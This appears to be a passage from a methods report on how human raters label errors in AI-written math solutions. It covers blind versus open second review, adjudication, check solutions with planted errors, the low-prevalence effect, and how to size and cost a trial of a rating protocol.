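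An accuracy requirement does not necessarily remove this problem. *MathDebugger* (Liang and colleagues) excluded the work of any annotator whose accuracy fell below 90%, measured against the consensus label after adjudication. If everyone misses an error, the consensus label is wrong too, and the miss counts as a correct judgement. The threshold also allows many misses when the consensus label is right. Only 30.5% of the answers in the final set were wrong, so an annotator who raised no false alarms could miss almost a third of the wrong answers and still reach 90%.

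Giving raters different work is one way to make their blind spots overlap less. For example, one could solve the problem before reading the solution while another justifies each step. Raters with different training may also help, since people who took the same course could have learned the same false rule. Nobody has tested either idea on step raters.

### How projects settle their labels

Two recent projects show alternatives to voting and adjudication. In *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026), people with biological expertise checked the steps of laboratory procedures, some of which contained errors planted by a language model. In *RMA* (2026), mathematicians judged whole AI-written solutions to research problems.

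| Project | Who judges each solution | What happens when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | At least three non-experts | The majority label stands |
| Liang and colleagues | Two trained annotators, then an expert reviewer | A domain expert decides |
| Pandit and colleagues | One initial annotation and three rounds of review | The reviewers resolve it |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Usually one physicist, plus a debate between AI models | The lead author decides |
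| Shao and colleagues | Two reviewers, for the procedures the project collected itself | The project drops the record |
| *RMA* | Experts working independently | The verdict is "inconclusive" |

Liang and colleagues had 30 annotators and 10 reviewers, and spent about $50,000 over two months on the question labels. Annotators agreed less on harder questions. Kappa for whether a question was sound was 0.88 on questions based on grade-school problems and 0.72 on those based on competition problems. Since half the questions were faulty, this implies that the two annotators disagreed on about 6% of the easier questions and 14% of the harder ones. Experts would have had to settle roughly 340 of the 2,400 harder questions.

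Pandit and colleagues report that each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and four hours in the longest case. At 153 minutes each, 200 solutions would take 510 hours, which matches their reported total of over 500. The 63 minutes therefore probably cover all three reviews, at about 21 minutes each. A reviewer could check an existing annotation in that time but probably not grade an olympiad proof from the beginning. Pandit and colleagues call the reviews independent agreement checks but also describe reviewers checking the annotations, so it is unclear how independent the reviews were.

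Yeadon and colleagues combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two AI models. In the debate, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each solution, GPT-5.5 challenged the label and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each solution separately, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The lead author then compared this verdict with the physicist's label without knowing the source of either, so could not favour the physicists or the AI models by reputation.

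In the solutions that both sources had labelled, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct 95.6% of the time and on whether the reasoning contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random placement. Using one source's labels instead of the other's would therefore have changed the test set in many places.

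The lead author had to set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions. These included 16 of the 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer, but only 26 of the other 213 (12%). One person's judgement therefore largely determined the labels for the type of error that mattered most to the study. Hiding the source of each label removed one possible bias, but it couldn't make that judgement more reliable. Having a second person adjudicate those 24 solutions would have taken little extra work and shown how much the labels depended on the lead author.

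The AI models in the debate may also have shared blind spots with the models that wrote the solutions. GPT-5.5 wrote a third of the solutions, and an earlier version of Claude wrote another third. Yeadon and colleagues checked two of their AI judges for a similar problem and found no significant difference in how well the judges detected errors in solutions from their own model family and in other solutions. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

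Shao and colleagues excluded 591 records with unresolved review findings, about 2% of the total. Dropping disputed records keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, and a large project has enough data to do without them. Dropping them from a test set is more harmful, because they probably include many of the plausible errors that the test should measure.

*RMA* keeps these cases visible in the first of its two sets of problems. It counts a solution as correct only if every assigned expert judged it correct, as incorrect only if every expert judged it incorrect, and as inconclusive otherwise. Under this rule, three independent raters who each miss 40% of errors would pass a flawed solution as correct only 6% of the time, though many other flawed solutions would be inconclusive. If each rater also had a 10% false-alarm rate, about 27% of sound solutions would be inconclusive too. Test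 designers could report results on the inconclusive solutions separately instead of forcing a label on them.

None of these projects compared majority voting with adjudication on the same solutions. The case for adjudication rests on the arithmetic and on the fact that a rater who finds a real mistake can usually show it to someone else.

### Whether the second rater sees the first label

A second rater can judge a solution blind, without seeing the first rater's label, or open, with the label in view. Open review is faster, especially if the first rater has written down a reason, but a second rater who defers to the first adds no evidence.

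Even partial deference lets more errors through. If two raters each miss 40% of errors independently, both miss the same 16% of errors. If the second rater instead sees the first label and adopts it without checking half the time, both miss 28%. Their agreement on flawed solutions rises from 52% to 76%, even though together they catch fewer errors.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well experts correct a score they can see is wrong. The researchers recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece and showed each one a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could easily work out the fair score, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly described the 5 as coming from a human colleague or an AI system.

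Teachers then gave their own scores. The table shows how far, on average, those scores were from the fair score. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away.

| Given score | Described as human | Described as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics (0.30 points, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference (95% confidence interval from 0.63 points closer to the fair score to 0.41 points further away).

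For a rating project, the size of the remaining error matters more than the label on the score. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the score, their own scores ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from a fair score they could read off a checklist. The given score probably pulled theirs towards it, but Goulas and colleagues can't measure that effect because no group graded the exercise without seeing a score. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons to avoid very high or very low marks.

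Teachers corrected less of the error when the score was too lenient, and a lenient score is the closer parallel to a missed error in step-level rating. The comparison is loose because the teachers were choosing a mark for work that someone had already checked, not looking for a mistake.

The effect of the AI label may also be smaller among mathematically trained raters. It was clear among humanities teachers, at 0.53 points, but small and not statistically significant among teachers of science, technology and mathematics. Goulas and colleagues warn against reading too much into differences between subgroups.

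The paper attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both conditions, which makes this explanation doubtful. They also answered the competence questions after grading, so their answers may partly justify what they had already done.

People can also give a second opinion too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI system's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Extra information about the patient did help. A step rater who sees a colleague's label could also wrongly treat it as independent, even though both have read the same persuasive text. If they agree, the second rater has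 less reason to be confident than it seems.

This evidence is indirect, but it favours blind second ratings. Shao and colleagues hid the language model's proposed correctness labels, error locations and error types from both reviewers. Blind rating takes longer than checking a label, so a project with little money could limit it to its test set and a sample of its training data.

Letting raters see each other's work is less risky once both have recorded a verdict. If they disagree, each can read the other's reason and correct an obvious oversight, while the project keeps both original labels. If they still disagree, an adjudicator can read both reasons with the raters' names and job titles removed. The adjudicator should be able to reject both labels, since both raters may have marked the wrong step, or to leave the solution unresolved.

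The adjudicator should also review a random sample of solutions that both raters accepted, mixed in with the disputed ones. Otherwise the adjudicator knows that someone has questioned every solution, and nobody looks for errors that both raters missed. Suppose half of all solutions are flawed and raters have the miss and false-alarm rates used above. If they miss errors independently, about 17% of the solutions they both accept will be flawed. If 30% of errors are ones that every rater misses, the share rises to about 28%. An adjudicator can detect that difference only with a method that can catch those errors, such as solving the problem from scratch or checking the steps by computer.

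## Testing raters and protocols on solutions with known errors

If two raters and an adjudicator all overlook an error, no one can tell from their labels. A project team can find out how often this happens by giving raters solutions with known errors. The team can also use these solutions to screen and monitor raters and to compare two versions of a protocol.

### Screening and hidden checks in PRM800K

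Lightman and colleagues used both kinds of monitoring for PRM800K. They created gold labels for each check solution by marking the steps that a rater could reasonably label as incorrect. Before the main phase, every rater labelled 30 of these solutions, and the researchers admitted only those who agreed with the gold labels at least 75% of the time.

In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers picked another 10 to 20 problems as checks and mixed them at random into the ordinary work. They removed raters whose work slipped too far, and used the common mistakes to write teaching material for the others. They left all the check labels out of the training data.

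If each check solution counts as simply right or wrong, a rater needs 23 out of 30 to pass the screen. The table shows how often raters would pass, and how often they would pass a screen of 100 solutions with the same 75% bar:

| Rater's true accuracy | Passes with 30 solutions | Passes with 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | under 1% |
| 75% | 51% | 55% |
| 85% | 93% | over 99% |

The 30-solution screen keeps out most weak raters and rejects about one good rater in 14. The longer screen would admit fewer weak raters and reject fewer good ones, but it would take nearly eight hours instead of a little over two if each solution took 278 seconds, the time recorded for the greatest-common-factor solution.

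A single round contains too few checks to judge a rater fairly. Suppose a project applied the same 75% bar to 15 checks per round. A rater with a true accuracy of 85% would fall below it in 18% of rounds, and would have an 86% chance of falling below it at least once in ten rounds. Pooling each rater's checks over several rounds before removing anyone avoids most of these wrongful dismissals.

### Why agreement can overstate skill

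Gold labels can miss the same errors that raters miss, and so could the consensus labels behind *MathDebugger*'s accuracy floor. Suppose again that raters miss 40% of errors, and that 30% of errors go unnoticed by everyone, including the researchers who write the gold labels. The gold labels then cover only the other 70% of errors, and raters catch 60/70 of those, or 86%. The measured miss rate would be 14%, when the true rate is 40%. A rater who did notice one of the unlabeled errors would be marked wrong.

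Check solutions can also be too easy, because researchers prefer checks with an indisputable answer, and indisputable errors are often obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them immediately, which made the test useless for comparing reviewers. Creating subtler errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, which is consistent with how often Park and colleagues' readers overlooked omissions.

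Raters may also learn to recognise the check solutions. According to the *PRM800K* repository, every rater received the same ones, so raters who talked to each other could have identified them. A project can reduce this risk by drawing each rater's checks from a larger pool.

### Planted, expert-written and natural errors

Planting an error in a solution makes it possible to detect when all the raters miss the same mistake, because whoever inserted the error knows where it is. The original solution has to be sound, because a rater who flags an unnoticed error already in it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

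*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared planted bugs with natural ones in computer code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each one. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The natural bugs came from ordinary rating work, in which a rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

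The planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more serious on average than the natural ones. But the natural set included only bugs that someone had already caught, so this result doesn't show that planted errors are generally harder to spot. A project that collects check solutions from its own raters' flags will have the same bias and will leave out the plausible errors it most needs to measure.

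Another result suggests how many natural errors such a set could leave out. McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating. The gap doesn't cleanly measure what raters miss, because the critic selected the answers in the first group and may have persuaded some reviewers.

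Planted errors can also leave traces. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better, so the edits had left something detectable. In a worked solution, the most likely trace is an inconsistency. Suppose someone changes the factorisation in step 3 of a sound version of the greatest-common-factor solution to 2⁹·5⁴, but leaves the correct power of 2 in step 15. A rater can find the mistake by comparing the two steps, without checking whether either is correct. In the solution the model actually wrote, step 15 uses the wrong power too. Whoever plants an error should therefore carry its effects through to the end.

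### Scoring the verdict and the flaw separately

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) assembled solutions with known flaws from several sources and scored judges on whether they correctly called a solution sound or flawed and whether they identified the same flaw as the experts. The judges were AI models that are now outdated, with some human comparisons.

The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes how each set was made. For a set based on university-level theorem questions, GPT-4 planted errors in sound solutions, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the results. For a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted 198 flawed solutions, and specialists, most with doctorates, revised 165 of them. The specialists aimed to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet, while keeping the first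 error unambiguous. A medical set used GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions.

| Flawed solutions | Best model named the right flaw | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem questions, planted by a model | 87.4% | 90.5%, model shown the sound solution |
| Science questions, mostly revised by experts | 69.1% | 78.5%, model shown the sound solution |
| Medical questions, a model's own mistakes | 80.4% | 34.4%, one clinician |

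Expert revision probably made the errors harder to find, although the subjects also differ. Part of the difficulty was disagreement about what the flaw was. Even with the sound solution for comparison, a model identified the same first error as the expert in only 78.5% of the science solutions. Another AI model checked whether the descriptions of the flaw matched, which could have favoured some wordings.

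Judges can rank differently on the two scores. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as accurate as those of o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, but was worse at naming the flaw. A screening test for human raters should therefore score both the accuracy of their verdicts and their ability to name the flaw.

Part of the programming set comes close to testing whether judges can find flaws in solutions that reach the right answer. Judges read faulty explanations of whether a program worked. When the explanation reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified the flaw 76.8% of the time and human experts 59.6%. When the explanation reached the right verdict for a bad reason, these figures fell to 40.1% and 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues caution that low agreement among the experts may mean that some of these flaws were ambiguous. Even so, a check set of wrong-answer solutions would probably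 overstate how well raters find flaws behind a right answer.

Natural errors take more work to verify than planted ones. For the medical set, two clinicians judged each answer, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key, and the researchers marked those questions as unreliable. A practical check set would combine planted errors, whose positions are certain, with a smaller number of natural errors that specialists have had hours to examine. Scoring the two groups separately would show whether success on planted errors predicts success on natural ones.

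Grading the errors by subtlety also makes a check set more informative, because human raters who all catch the blatant errors can still differ widely on the subtle ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

### How often errors should appear

Only 13.2% of solutions in the main phase of PRM800K ended in a correct answer, so raters could expect an error in nearly every one. The students in Zhou and colleagues' display experiment could expect the same. Raters who check the work of a much stronger model may instead see dozens of sound solutions between errors.

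People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) first reported this effect in the laboratory. The miss rate was 7% when half the images contained a target and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found the same effect in a radiology practice. Researchers slipped known cancer cases into the normal workload, where cancers remained rare, and radiologists missed a larger share of them than in a laboratory session with many cancers.

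When targets are rare, people mainly want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people much less willing to say "present", by 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so 1.8 may be an overestimate. If step raters react in the same way, those who see few errors will miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms than those who see mostly flawed solutions.

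The same effect occurs in data labelling. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for images of cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

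They then ran a randomised experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. One in five of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. A third of the images were checks, after which participants learned the right answer. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the checks for some groups and 50% for others. In the 20% groups, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the ordinary images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. In the 50% groups, misses fell and false alarms rose, so the two error rates were much closer. The balanced checks raised the overall share of cancerous cells only from 20% to 30%.

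Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no label, and Epping and colleagues also used the checks to correct these probabilities for systematic bias. In the groups with 20% checks, nine-person votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine corrected probabilities and then correcting the average missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%.

Raters' beliefs about the error rate seem to matter more than the rate itself. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had hundreds of people classify skin lesions on the same platform. Those who learned the right answer after each image became more reluctant to report cancer when it was rarer, and this reluctance carried over to their next set of images. Without feedback, rarity had no significant effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that both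 experts and novices adjusted to the rate only when they had feedback. The students in the reanalysed experiment got no feedback in the main task, but the researchers had told them how common the cancerous cells were.

Step raters seldom learn which of their labels were wrong, which might keep them from adjusting their ratings to how common errors are. But visible reference answers also give feedback, because they show raters whether most solutions are flawed or sound. Instructions can have the same effect. Partway through the medical work for *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that the model got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician, who judged every question, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before this warning and 57.6% afterwards. The other clinicians' rate of agreement, as a group, did not change. The researchers didn't assign the warning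 at random, so the later questions may have differed in other ways.

Planted errors can make raters more alert, but perhaps only to errors of the same kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare T or a rare O among similar shapes, and added trials with known targets and feedback. When every added target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the reverse held when every added target was an O. A project that plants only arithmetic slips may therefore train its raters to look for those. Its planted errors should also include missing cases, false general claims and theorems used outside their conditions.

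There is also evidence against relying on planted targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

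None of these experiments used written reasoning, so any error frequency chosen for step raters is a guess. If raters get feedback on the checks, making about half of the checks flawed is a reasonable start and gives the project similar amounts of data on misses and false alarms. To measure misses under normal conditions, the project should instead give no feedback and add few enough checks to keep the overall error rate nearly unchanged. If 5% of ordinary solutions are flawed, replacing a tenth of the solutions with checks, half of them flawed, raises the overall rate to 9.5%.

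### A trial of one protocol choice

To test whether raters catch more errors when they must write down their own working for each step, a project should randomly assign raters, rather than solutions, to a form that requires this or to the ordinary form, because someone who has practised writing out their working may keep doing so on the ordinary form. Both groups should judge the same solutions in random order, for the same hourly pay, with the rest of the protocol unchanged.

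The set needs flawed solutions with wrong answers, flawed solutions with right answers, and sound solutions. The project should report misses separately for the two flawed groups, and report false alarms on the sound solutions. It should also count how often raters who rejected a flawed solution identified the step containing the error.

The number of solutions depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose the ordinary form has a miss rate of 40% and the project wants to detect a fall to 30%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each group must make this many judgements of flawed solutions:

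*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350

This figure applies to each kind of flawed solution that the project wants to analyse separately. Flawed solutions with correct final answers made up 24 of the 237 in Yeadon and colleagues' sample. At that rate, a project would have to examine about 3,500 solutions to find 350 of them, so planting errors that leave the final answer unchanged may be the only practical way to get enough. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20% would take about 200 sound solutions per group, while detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700.

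The formula assumes independent judgements, but judgements by the same rater tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges *m* flawed solutions and the correlation between those judgements is *ρ*, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 flawed solutions per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 690 judgements, or 35 raters. Showing the same problem to several raters also adds less information than showing each rater a different one.

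The analysis must also account for this repetition. Recchia and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole clusters of related items, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes the same method applied to whole papers. A rating trial should resample both raters and problems, because chance variation in either can look like a real difference.

Finally, the project needs to compare the gain with its cost. Take 1,000 solutions, half of them flawed, and raters who earn $36 an hour. Suppose the ordinary form takes ten minutes per solution, and the form with written working takes fifteen and reduces misses from 40% to 30%. The table also includes the option of paying a second rater to use the ordinary form, with a flag from either rater counting:

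| Protocol | Cost | Errors caught | Cost per caught error | Cost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, ordinary form | $6,000 | 300 | $20 | |
| One rater, written working | $9,000 | 350 | $26 | $60 |
| Two raters, independent misses | $12,000 | 420 | $29 | $50 |
| Two raters, 30% of errors fool everyone | $12,000 | 343 | $35 | $140 |

In this example, written working catches extra errors more cheaply than a second rater does, but only if raters miss many of the same errors. The costs exclude reviewing false flags, which a second rater would add to. They also depend heavily on how common errors are. If only 5% of the solutions were flawed, one rater using the ordinary form would catch 30 errors at $200 each.
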